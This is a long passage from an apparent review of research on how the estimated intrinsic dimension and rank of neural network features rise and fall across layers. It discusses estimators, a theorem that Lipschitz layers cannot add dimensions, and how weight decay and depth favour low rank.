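Ansuini and colleagues compared a trained VGG-16 with one that had random initial weights. In the untrained network, the dimension stayed nearly constant across the layers. They attribute this to random layers acting roughly like rotations, which preserve the low dimension of the input. Training raised the dimension in the middle of the network and lowered it at the end. The number of principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance followed much the same profile before and after training, so this linear measure misses the change.

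They also trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels at random. The network memorised all the training images, but the labels contained no general pattern to learn. Its dimension grew through the second half of the layers until it almost reached ten, the number of output units. With the correct labels, the dimension fell steadily. The fall in the later layers therefore seems to depend on labels that are related to the images.

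The small network had no early rise with the correct labels, and this led to a test of where the rise comes from. To every pixel of an image $x_i$, Ansuini and colleagues added the same random amount of brightness, up to 100 times the scale of the random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_i^\star = x_i + 100\,\xi_i.$$

This stretches the data far along one direction. The estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3, because nearest neighbours were now mostly images of similar brightness. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of test images correctly, but the estimate now rose and then fell across its layers. The early layers apparently removed the brightness differences, so the other directions affected the estimate again. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the large variation in brightness and contrast among natural photographs causes the rise in the same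 way.

The experiment gives the best explanation of the hump so far, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks create dimensions. Random brightness adds a way for the images to vary, so the true dimension of the input can't have dropped from 13 to 3. Only the estimate rose again in the early layers, as the theorem of Schulte and Rügamer requires. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also warns that stretched data can appear one-dimensional when its dimension is estimated. On the synthetic data in that study, the measured dimension fell from layer to layer with no initial rise.

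### The link to test accuracy

Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension at the last hidden layer using about 2,000 training images drawn from all the categories. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new images. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses) was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the ResNets alone.

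A referee asked Ansuini and colleagues whether the link between dimension and error also holds when one network is trained from different random starting weights. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fifty times and found no correlation (r = −0.003). They point out that the trained copies hardly differed in accuracy, so there was little variation for the dimension to predict. Still, the strong correlation comes from comparing 14 different designs, and a better design could lower both the dimension and the error without one causing the other.

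Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared output dimension with accuracy across classes in ResNet-152. Among 895 ImageNet classes with 1,300 training images each, the output dimension ranged from 13 to 29 but had very little to do with how accurately the network classified each class. A low final dimension may still be a sign of a good network overall.

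### Which layers raise the estimate

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall in two smaller networks, one trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated dimension with a local and a global method. The local one uses distances to nearest neighbours, as TwoNN does. The global one links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measures distances along these links, and finds the dimension of the sphere whose distances match best. Both methods gave the same trend, so the rise and fall is less likely to be an artifact of one formula.

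Recanatesi and colleagues also measured the steps within a layer separately. ReLUs raised the dimension by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19, an increase they describe as consistent, although that range includes no change. A factor of 1.16 would roughly double the dimension over five layers if nothing counteracted it. The weight matrices before the ReLUs caused most of the compression. Early convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, tended to raise the dimension too.

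Doubling the number of units in each layer of the clothing network raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and barely changed the dimensions. Training the ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 instead of the 10 of CIFAR-10 didn't raise them much either. Recanatesi and colleagues conclude that the demands of the task, rather than the space available, set the dimension. The CIFAR-100 result fits this conclusion only if sorting small pictures into 100 classes takes hardly more dimensions than sorting them into 10.

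### Why extra dimensions could help

Recanatesi and colleagues think that the early layers generate features and the later layers select among them. Generating more features than the task needs in the end makes sense because adding a coordinate may make it possible to separate classes that no line could separate before.

No line can separate the corners of a square if (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to class A and (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to class B. Such a line would need weights for which $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is negative on A and positive on B. Adding the two conditions for A gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, while adding the two for B gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and these cannot both be true.

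Now let one ReLU unit compute a third coordinate,

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. The quantity $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$ is then 0 for both points of class A and 1 for both points of class B. A flat plane halfway between separates the classes.

Recanatesi and colleagues refer to a theorem that T. M. Cover published in 1965, which shows how general this is. Suppose $N$ points lie in $d$ dimensions with no special alignment (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Of the $2^N$ ways to divide them into two labelled classes, a flat boundary can produce

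$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For four points in a plane, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are the labelling above and its reverse. In three dimensions, a flat boundary can produce all 16. With 20 points, a line in the plane can produce 382 of about a million labellings, while a flat boundary in nine dimensions can produce exactly half.

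This is a good argument for expansion, but it concerns linear dimension. If the inputs fill the whole square, the ReLU unit folds it along a diagonal into a third dimension, but the folded square still has an intrinsic dimension of 2. A network can get the full benefit of Cover's theorem without any rise in intrinsic dimension, so the theorem doesn't explain the hump in the TwoNN estimates. The removal of brightness differences explains it better.

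### Scale and training in ResNet-152

The referees also questioned how well defined these dimensions are. One argued that a real object can change in infinitely many continuous ways without becoming a different kind of object. Its true dimension would then be infinite, and any finite estimate would depend on noise and on how densely the sample covers those variations.

One way to study this is to vary the scale on purpose. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, introduced Gride, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. In the version that Doimo uses, it compares the distance $r_{2k}$ to a point's $2k$-th neighbour with the distance $r_k$ to its $k$-th. There are $2k-1$ points inside the ball that reaches out to the $2k$-th neighbour, and the $k$-th neighbour is the middle one. If the density is even, the ball out to this middle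 point has about half the volume, so $(r_k/r_{2k})^d \approx 1/2$ and

$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}.$$

Gride itself fits the full distribution of these ratios by maximum likelihood. With $k = 1$ it is the same as TwoNN, and a larger $k$ estimates the dimension at a larger scale without discarding any points.

Denti and colleagues estimated the dimension of 5,000 points along a noisy spiral in three dimensions. When they compared the distances from each point to its second and fourth nearest neighbours, which mostly reflect the noise, the estimate was 3.01. It fell to 1.56 with the 250th and 500th neighbours, and to 1.00, the correct value for a curve, with the 750th and 1,500th.

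Doimo applied Gride to ResNet-152 with 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. The dimension again rose and fell, with its peak at layer 34. But the estimates became smaller as the neighbourhoods grew, especially in the layers with high dimension, so the height of the peak depends on the scale. Part of this decline in the estimates could be an error of the estimator. For 32,000 points spread evenly through a 50-dimensional cube, Gride gave a dimension of 34 with the nearest neighbours and 30 with the 16th and 32nd, even though a cube has the same dimension at every scale.

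Doimo also followed the profile while ResNet-152 was learning, using the second and fourth neighbours throughout. Before training, the first convolution lowered the dimension from 45 to 18, and the profile had no hump. During training, the estimates rose to their highest values within the first 8 to 13 of 90 passes through the training data. Over the remaining passes, the dimension fell slowly in the layers towards the output and stayed about the same in roughly the first 10 to 30 layers.

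Untrained networks have no common dimension profile to serve as a baseline. The profile was flat in the VGG-16 of Ansuini and colleagues, the local estimate rose through almost all of the ResNet of Recanatesi and colleagues, and the estimate fell in Doimo's ResNet-152. In all three cases, training raised the estimates in the early layers, which is better evidence that learning has an effect than the shape of any single trained profile.

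### Where the peak falls

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, tested whether the hump looks the same for other kinds of images. They trained three VGGs and three ResNets on each of eleven image collections to tell two classes apart, mostly with 1,750 training images. They estimated the dimension from the distances to 20 neighbours. The table shows the averages over the six networks, with depth measured from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

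| Images | Peak dimension | Depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 39 | 0.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14 | 0.47 |
| **Natural images, average** | **29** | **0.57** |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 0.40 |
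| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |
| **Medical images, average** | **21** | **0.35** |

Konz and Mazurowski suggest that medical tasks rely on less abstract features, so a network can start compressing sooner. On average, the dimension peaks earlier for medical images than for natural images at all six training-set sizes they tried, but the individual collections overlap a lot. The peak for ImageNet is at the same depth as for three of the medical collections, and the peak for knee X-rays is later. Because there are only four natural collections and seven medical ones, house numbers and prostate MRI strongly affect the difference in averages.

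Across natural and medical collections taken together, those with a higher estimated dimension in their raw pixels also had a higher peak dimension inside the networks (r = 0.89). The peak was roughly twice the dimension estimated from the pixels. This fits the idea that the early layers bring out variation already present in the images, but it doesn't show that brightness and contrast had hidden that variation.

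Konz and Mazurowski found a peak dimension of 39 for ImageNet, far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found. Konz and Mazurowski used a different estimator, trained their networks on far fewer images, and mixed two classes in each estimate. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

### Other networks and other estimators

Even among image networks, not all have a single hump. Doimo found two in the largest version of Image GPT, which learns without labels to predict an image pixel by pixel. The dimension peaks around block 12 of 48, falls to about 24 in the middle blocks, and rises again to 28 around block 41. The smallest version has a single hump. In both versions, the dimension at the output is close to that at the input, which makes sense for a network that has to produce whole images.

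Awadhiya (2025), in *The Inductive Bottleneck*, reports nearly the opposite of a hump in small vision transformers trained without labels. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the effective rank was 58% of the layer's 384 units at the start, about 30% a few layers later and 92% at the end. On satellite images it stayed above 90% throughout. These figures describe the linear spread of features for image patches, so they don't contradict a hump in the intrinsic dimension of whole images, but they do show that not every deep network needs a late fall.

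Outside vision, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that dimension rises early, plateaus and then falls late in networks that make predictions from tables of data. It measured dimension by counting the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, the same measure that did not distinguish trained from untrained VGG-16 networks. Researchers have also measured early rises in language models.

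For image classifiers, Huang and colleagues confirmed the rise and fall in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with three estimators. One of them compares both the distances and the angles between neighbours with those in simulated data of known dimension. They ran it in two versions, which differ only in whether the average angle has to match the simulation. At the output, the versions nearly agree. At the layer where the version without this requirement peaks, they differ enormously:

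| Network | Peak layer, average angle must match | Peak layer, no such requirement | Output, average angle must match | Output, no such requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17 | 115 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 197 | 18 | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | 37 | 248 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 245 | 24 | 31 |

In the version that has to match the average angle, the supposed peak layer of AlexNet has a lower dimension than the output, and in VGG-16 the two are equal. Huang and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the version without this requirement here, because the average angle is misleading when some points lie much further from the centre of the cloud than others, as happens with images of unequal contrast. On artificial data of this kind with 70 dimensions, the version that matches the average angle gave 17, and the other gave 61.

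## Whether a measured rise in dimension is real

Several estimators show the dimension rising through the early layers of image classifiers, yet Schulte and Rügamer prove that almost no layer in common use can raise it. They conclude that the estimators do not track the true dimension of the features, even roughly. The theorem holds, but it concerns an exact dimension, which describes the features only in the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods, while every measurement uses neighbourhoods of finite size.

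### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Such a function can move two points apart, but by a factor of $L$ at most. For a weight matrix, the smallest possible $L$ is the largest singular value. For a ReLU it is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never increases the distance between two points. Pooling and normalisation layers are Lipschitz too. A residual connection around a branch with constant $L$ has a constant of at most $1+L$. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network of Lipschitz layers is itself Lipschitz.

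Standard self-attention weights the positions in a text by products of their vectors, so its sensitivity to small changes can grow without limit as the vectors get longer. It is still Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such a set. This restriction weakens the result only slightly, since the proof only uses small neighbourhoods.

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of a layer's inputs and $\nu$ the distribution of its outputs. Every input within distance $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within distance $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball around $f(x)$ holds at least as large a share of the data:

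$$\nu\big(B(f(x),L\rho)\big) \ge \mu\big(B(x,\rho)\big).$$

If the inputs have dimension $d$ at $x$, the share on the right shrinks like $\rho^d$. With $r = L\rho$, the share of outputs within distance $r$ of $f(x)$ is then at least about $r^d/L^d$. If the outputs had a higher dimension, this share would shrink faster than $r^d$ and eventually drop below the bound, however large $L$ is. The outputs therefore have dimension at most $d$, and the same holds at every later layer. If a layer's inverse is also Lipschitz, the dimension stays the same. Feng and colleagues reached a similar result through the ranks of matrix products.

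Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimated dimension rose even within single ImageNet classes in ResNet-34, so mixing classes whose features have different dimensions does not fully explain the measured rise. The theorem also applies to each class separately.

### The exact dimension of prompts and photographs

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove something more drastic. A model has a finite vocabulary, so one could list all its possible prompts one after another. Each prompt that can occur has some probability $c$ above zero, and a ball around its features holds at least that share of the data at any radius. The pointwise dimension is then

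$$0 \le d(x) \le \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log c}{\log r} = 0,$$

because $\log c$ stays fixed while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity. The exact dimension is therefore zero at every layer, whatever an estimator returns.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this to images. A stored photograph is also one of finitely many grids of numbers, but they regard that as a side effect of recording light, which varies continuously, whereas words are discrete to begin with. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't make the exact dimension much more useful. If continuous sensor noise affects every pixel value independently, the exact dimension of the photographs is the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for VGG-16. That upper limit is too high to rule out any dimension measured in the later layers.

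### How an estimate can rise when the dimension does not

The common estimators use the ratios of distances to farther and nearer neighbours, and they return a large number when these ratios are close to 1. If every point has its nearest neighbour at distance 1 and its second nearest at 1.1, TwoNN gives 1/ln 1.1, or 10.5. A layer that multiplies both distances by ten leaves this estimate unchanged, but a layer that adds 1 to both lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to 20.5.

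Stretching can change the ratios in this way. If 1,000 points are scattered evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.00001, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.0005 away, and the width changes that distance by at most 0.02%. TwoNN therefore gives about 1, although the strip is two-dimensional. If a layer then stretches the width 100,000-fold, the strip becomes a square. Nearest neighbours are now about 0.016 apart, in all directions, and TwoNN gives about 2, although the exact dimension has not changed.

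This doesn't contradict the inequality in the proof. The layer has $L$ = 100,000, so the inequality compares a ball of radius 0.016 in the square with a ball of radius 0.00000016 in the strip. At that radius the strip looks two-dimensional, but the sample has almost no points that close together. Detecting the second dimension before the stretch would take well over 100,000 points.

The numerical rank can rise in the same way. The matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.000001)$ has rank 2, but its numerical rank at a tolerance of 0.001 is 1. Multiplying it by $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.000001,\ 1)$ gives

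$$BA = \mathrm{diag}(0.000001,\ 0.000001).$$

The two singular values are now equal, so the numerical rank is 2. The rule that a product never has a higher rank than its factors applies only to the exact rank. An absolute cut-off doesn't solve the problem. *Learning to Compress* counts the singular values above a fixed number, regardless of the largest one. With a cut-off of 0.001, the count drops from 1 for $A$ to 0 for $BA$, but multiplying $A$ by a million raises its count from 1 to 2.

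Huang and colleagues give a less artificial example, using 70-dimensional data whose points differ in overall size much as photographs differ in contrast. One version of their estimator put the dimension at 22.8 before they divided each point by its known size, and at 71.9 afterwards. A normalisation layer similarly rescales every vector to about the same length, so it could triple an estimate without adding any dimensions.

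Curvature can have this effect too. The ReLUs that Recanatesi and colleagues measured raised the estimated dimension on average, although a ReLU never increases the distance between two points and so cannot raise the exact dimension. The estimate may rise because ReLUs fold the surface on which the features lie. If the sample is so sparse that neighbouring points are about as far apart as the folds, the surface can seem to have extra dimensions.

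### Why calling the estimates lower bounds does not help

Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension and found that distance-based estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension grew. Huang and colleagues explain that this happens because neighbourhoods in high dimensions reach across a sizable part of the cloud. In a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, a ball around the centre needs a radius of $5000^{-1/50}$, or 0.84, to contain one point in 5,000. Most neighbourhoods therefore extend beyond the edge of the data, where there are no points.

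This is why Ansuini and colleagues treat their high estimates as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer reply that lower bounds are useful for comparing layers only if layers with higher estimates reliably have higher true dimensions. If they did, the true dimension would rise with the estimates, which the theorem rules out.

If 100 is a lower bound on the dimension of the features in the middle of a network, then the photographs must also have at least 100 dimensions, because no layer can add any. The estimate for the pixels, which was 30 in AlexNet, would then be far too low.

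### Measurements in three language models

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They applied the Gride estimator to the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, using six pairs of neighbours, from the first and second nearest to the 32nd and 64th nearest. The average estimate rose in all three models, especially in the early layers.

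Neighbours moved apart as the estimates rose. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about the same amount as the distances to the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios between these distances moved towards 1. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

Schulte and Rügamer considered three possible reasons why the points spread out:

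- **Layer width.** Points in wider spaces tend to be further apart, but all three models have 4,096 units in every layer. In a separate simulation with 50 true dimensions, changing the width of the surrounding space hardly affected the estimates.
- **Direction.** The vectors of different passages might turn away from each other. But their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, barely changed with depth. It was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia.
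- **Length.** The vectors grew longer from layer to layer, in a pattern much like that of the neighbour distances.

They rule out the first two and consider length the likely driver. But growing length cannot be the whole explanation, because making all vectors longer by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image networks they tested, the vectors mostly got shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose early on. The estimates depend on whether the cloud expands more in some directions than in others, so Schulte and Rügamer turned to the cloud's spectrum.

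### The match with spectral entropy

For each layer, Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the normalised covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. The entropy rose and fell across the layers in nearly the same pattern as the dimension estimates in the language models, four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They therefore suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

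There is a mathematical reason to expect this for simple clouds. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, considers Gaussian points with variance $\lambda_k$ along the $k$-th direction. The squared distance between two such points is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians, with weights proportional to the variances. An old approximation replaces this sum with an ordinary chi-squared variable whose number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$, is the participation ratio. The second-nearest neighbour is then about $2^{1/\nu}$ times as far away as the nearest, so TwoNN returns roughly $\nu$. (Hadfield's own measure of dimension uses the same formula with standard deviations in place of variances.)

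The approximation matches the bulk of the distances better than the very small ones, so it fails when the sample is dense. For 1,000 points in the plane, where the true dimension is 2, Hadfield obtained 1.514 from the spectrum and 1.942 from TwoNN. A thousand points fill a plane densely enough for the nearest neighbours to reveal both directions.

Real features also differ from Gaussian data. Ansuini and colleagues compared VGG-16 features with Gaussian data that had the same spectrum, and therefore the same entropy, but the TwoNN estimate was far higher for the Gaussian data. Entropy may well explain why the estimates rise and fall across layers, but it cannot determine their size.

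### Data without stretched directions

If stretched directions cause the rise, it should be absent in data that have none. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* uses such data, generated synthetically from a random set of grammar-like rules. Each class label is replaced by one of several equivalent groups of high-level features, each of those features by one of several groups of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. The classes depend on these groupings, and no direction is stretched the way brightness is in photographs.

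In a convolutional network trained on these data, the estimated dimension $d$ fell steadily with depth. The estimate came from how fast the average distance $\delta$ to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of points $P$ grows, using $\delta \propto P^{-1/d}$. The paper attributes the fall to the absence of spurious or noisy directions.

The paper tested one network on one set of rules, and it did not add a stretched direction to see whether the rise would appear. Ansuini and colleagues did this in their brightness experiment, where the rise appeared in a small digit network only after they added random brightness. Together, the two results are good evidence that stretching is one cause of the rise. They do not show that it is the only cause, or that language models have anything comparable to brightness.

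### Dimension at the scale of the data

Researchers who measure a rise can reply that they never set out to find the exact dimension. Ansuini and colleagues state that the intrinsic dimension of real data always depends on the scale of distances used to measure it. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, build their method on this dependence. They require the density of the data to be constant within each neighbourhood, and use this to look for a range of scales at which neither measurement errors nor curvature inflates the estimate.

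The dimension at this scale also matters for what a later layer or a probe can use. Suppose a linear probe is trained to separate the upper half of the strip from the lower half. For its scores to differ by 1 between the two edges, it needs a weight of 100,000 before the stretch but only 1 after it. Training often penalises large weights, so the probe would probably fail before the stretch and succeed after it, even though the exact dimension is the same.

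In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If the strip ran diagonally through that range, rounding to these numbers would erase its width, and no later layer could recover it.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that future estimators should, at a minimum, give estimates that do not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. An estimator that uses only the points cannot meet this requirement in general. A thousand points on the strip cannot be told apart from a thousand points on a line with measurement errors of up to 0.000005 on either side. An estimator that returned 2 for the strip would therefore have to return 2 for the noisy line, which few people would want.

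The reply does require researchers to say which scale they mean. In every layer, TwoNN uses each point's two nearest neighbours, but these may be close to the point in one layer and far from it in the next, even relative to the size of the point cloud. A single curve of estimates across layers therefore mixes changes in the features with changes in the scale.

### Which claims survive

Feng and colleagues correctly prove that no layer can increase the exact dimension. However, the numerical rank and the other measures that researchers compute in practice can all rise. The falls that Feng and colleagues measured in ImageNet networks are therefore experimental findings that their theorem did not guarantee.

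The idea that early layers create new dimensions holds up only if it means that they make faint variations in the features about as large as the dominant ones, not that they add new independent ways for the features to vary. Ansuini and colleagues come close to this reading when they compare the early rise to whitening, which rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance.

Schulte and Rügamer go too far when they call the estimated patterns "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. Their theorem rules out only the rises and is compatible with the late fall. But a falling estimate is weak evidence by itself that the exact dimension has dropped. For example, a layer that squeezed the square back into the strip would lower the estimate from 2 to 1 without merging any two points.

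## What makes dimension fall: weights, activation functions and training

Later layers can reduce the dimension of the features by merging inputs, that is, by mapping different inputs to the same features. They can also shrink the features along some directions without merging any inputs, which lowers the estimated dimension but not the true one. Weight matrices, activation functions and attention can all do both, and how much each does in a given network depends largely on training.

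### What a ReLU merges

Take a line of inputs $x$ from −1 to 1 and a layer with two ReLU units. If their weights are 1 and −1, the features are

$$h = (\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)).$$

Two ReLU units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, bend a line of inputs $x$ into a right-angled corner, with positive inputs on one axis and negative inputs on the other. The corner has linear rank 2, and for inputs evenly spaced around zero the participation ratio rises from 1 to 1.47. No two inputs map to the same point, because $h_1 - h_2 = x$.

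If both weights are 1, the features are $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which have linear rank 1. Both units are inactive for negative inputs, so all of these inputs map to (0, 0). With weights 1 and −1, one unit is active on each side of zero, and every input is preserved. The weight matrix has rank 1 in both cases, and the Jacobian's maximum rank is also 1, so neither rank distinguishes the layer that preserves every input from the one that merges half of them. With equal weights, a bias of 1 would also prevent the merger, since $x + 1$ is never negative on this line.

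ReLUs are probably not the main cause of the late fall, since Recanatesi and colleagues traced most of the compression to the weight matrices. But ReLUs do make features more alike in untrained networks. Their outputs are never negative, so the features of different inputs all lean the same way. In a very wide layer with random weights and no biases, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ produce features with cosine similarity

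$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

A wide ReLU layer with random weights turns perpendicular inputs into outputs about 71° apart, and after ten such layers they are about 29° apart. This lowers any measure of dimension that doesn't subtract the mean. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* shows that in random networks without normalisation, the rank of the features collapses quickly with depth. Batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of inputs and rescales the result, prevents this in linear and ReLU networks.

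### How weight decay lowers the rank of a weight matrix

Weight decay is a penalty on the squared weights that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) explain how it favours low-rank matrices in networks trained on small random batches of data.

For a single training example, the gradient for a fully connected layer is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It therefore has rank 1 at most, and the average gradient $G_t$ over a batch of $B$ examples has rank $B$ at most. With learning rate $\mu$ and weight decay $\lambda$, one training step is

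$$W_{t+1} = (1-2\mu\lambda)\,W_t - \mu\,G_t.$$

After $n$ steps, the original matrix has shrunk by a factor of $(1-2\mu\lambda)^n$, and the rest is a sum of $nB$ matrices of rank 1. Once the original has faded to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the current matrix, the current matrix is within that fraction of one whose rank is at most about

$$r = \frac{B\,\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the data or on the width of the layer. It assumes that the norm of the weight matrix converges during training, which Galanti and colleagues confirmed in several networks. For a convolutional layer, one has to multiply the bound by the number of image positions where the layer applies its weights.

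The bound is far too loose to explain the low ranks observed. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 6.8 million. Galanti and colleagues also trained a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer, for which the bound at $\epsilon = 0.3$ is about 7,100, below the width. But a random Gaussian matrix of this size already lies within 0.23 of a matrix of rank 7,100, relative to its largest singular value, so the bound would hold before any training.

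The experiments are more convincing. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNets, a VGG-16, fully connected networks and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and counted the singular values above a small fraction of the largest. Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to lower this count, as the formula suggests. Without weight decay, changing the batch size or learning rate had little effect.

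Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove the stronger result that after enough training with weight decay, the weight matrix of a ReLU network has a rank of approximately two. This result can't apply to every layer of a trained classifier, because some layers of ten-class networks have ten large singular values of nearly equal size.

### Why depth makes extra directions expensive

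Weight decay also affects which of the possible solutions has the smallest penalty. Suppose $L$ linear layers together have to multiply one direction by $s$. The sum of their squared weights is smallest when each layer multiplies it by $s^{1/L}$, which gives $L\,s^{2/L}$. For a product $X$ with several singular values $s_i$, the smallest possible sum is

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1 = X}\ \sum_\ell \|W_\ell\|_F^2 = L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

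The table compares one direction of strength 10 with ten directions of strength 1.

| Layers | One direction of strength 10 | Ten directions of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 50 |
| 20 | 25.2 | 200 |

The penalty favours many weak directions in a single layer but a few strong ones in a deep network. As the number of layers $L$ grows, $s^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value $s$, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank of $X$.

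*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends this to ReLU networks. The **bottleneck rank** of a function is the smallest $k$ for which one can compute $k$ numbers from the input and then compute the output from those numbers alone. Jacot proves that, as depth grows, the smallest penalty per layer ends up between the function's Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. The upper bound comes from a network that reduces the input to $k$ numbers, passes them unchanged through most of its layers, and computes the output at the end. Each middle layer needs $k$ weights of size 1, which add $k$ to the penalty.

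This bias toward low rank can make the rank too low. A network can project any finite set of distinct training inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then map each point to its correct output. For a deep enough network, the solution with the smallest weight norm is therefore close to rank 1, even if the task depends on many independent quantities. Jacot shows that the depth at which this happens grows with the amount of data, and argues that there is a range of intermediate depths where the smallest-norm solution has the true rank of the task.

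Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, quantify the effect for networks with one non-negative output. Suppose a 3-layer network fits the data and none of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm above 10. In the 30-layer network that fits the same data with the smallest weights, the square roots of the weight matrices' stable ranks have a harmonic mean of at most $10^{3/30}$, or about 1.26. With 300 layers, the bound is about 1.02, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. For two-class problems it approaches $\sqrt2$ instead, because a ReLU network needs two units to pass on both positive and negative values, as in the corner example.

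Small weights and depth together favour low rank, but gradient descent alone does not always lead to it. Timor and colleagues also studied a network with two hidden ReLU units, two training inputs and no weight decay. This network can fit the data with a first weight matrix of rank 1 if the two units' weight vectors point in opposite directions, so that each unit responds to one input. They prove that gradient descent with very small steps and small initial weights does not reach such a solution when the inputs are more than 90° apart. Of 288 training runs, 79 fitted the data, and none of those ended with weights close to rank 1.

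### Low-rank features from full-rank weights

Features can have a low effective rank even if no single weight matrix does, because multiplying many matrices makes the singular values of their product more uneven. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, argue that this biases deep networks toward low-rank features before training begins. They sampled 4,096 random networks at each of several depths and found that deeper networks usually had a lower effective rank in the layer before the output. They report the entropy without taking its exponential, so their value of 2 corresponds to an effective rank of 7.4. They also measured cosine similarities without subtracting the mean, so part of the fall in ReLU networks may come from features pointing in similar directions.

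Deeper networks still had a lower effective rank after training. Huh and colleagues found this with each of the five optimisers they used to train linear networks on the same task, including an evolutionary method that doesn't use gradients. They also found it when they chose the best of 100,000 random networks. To test the effect of the starting point, they gave shallow networks the same low-rank starting distribution as a 32-layer network, but the shallow networks still tended to end with a higher effective rank.

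This suggests that low-rank features are common across the possible weight settings of a deep network, so most search methods will find them. But the optimiser experiments used linear networks, and they compare the last layers of different networks, not successive layers of one network. Very deep networks also failed to fit some linear functions of high rank, and Huh and colleagues can't completely rule out that better optimisation would have solved this.

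Galanti and colleagues found that the rank of individual weight matrices fell noticeably only with weight decay. This is compatible with the features having a low effective rank without weight decay.

### Neural collapse and where it begins

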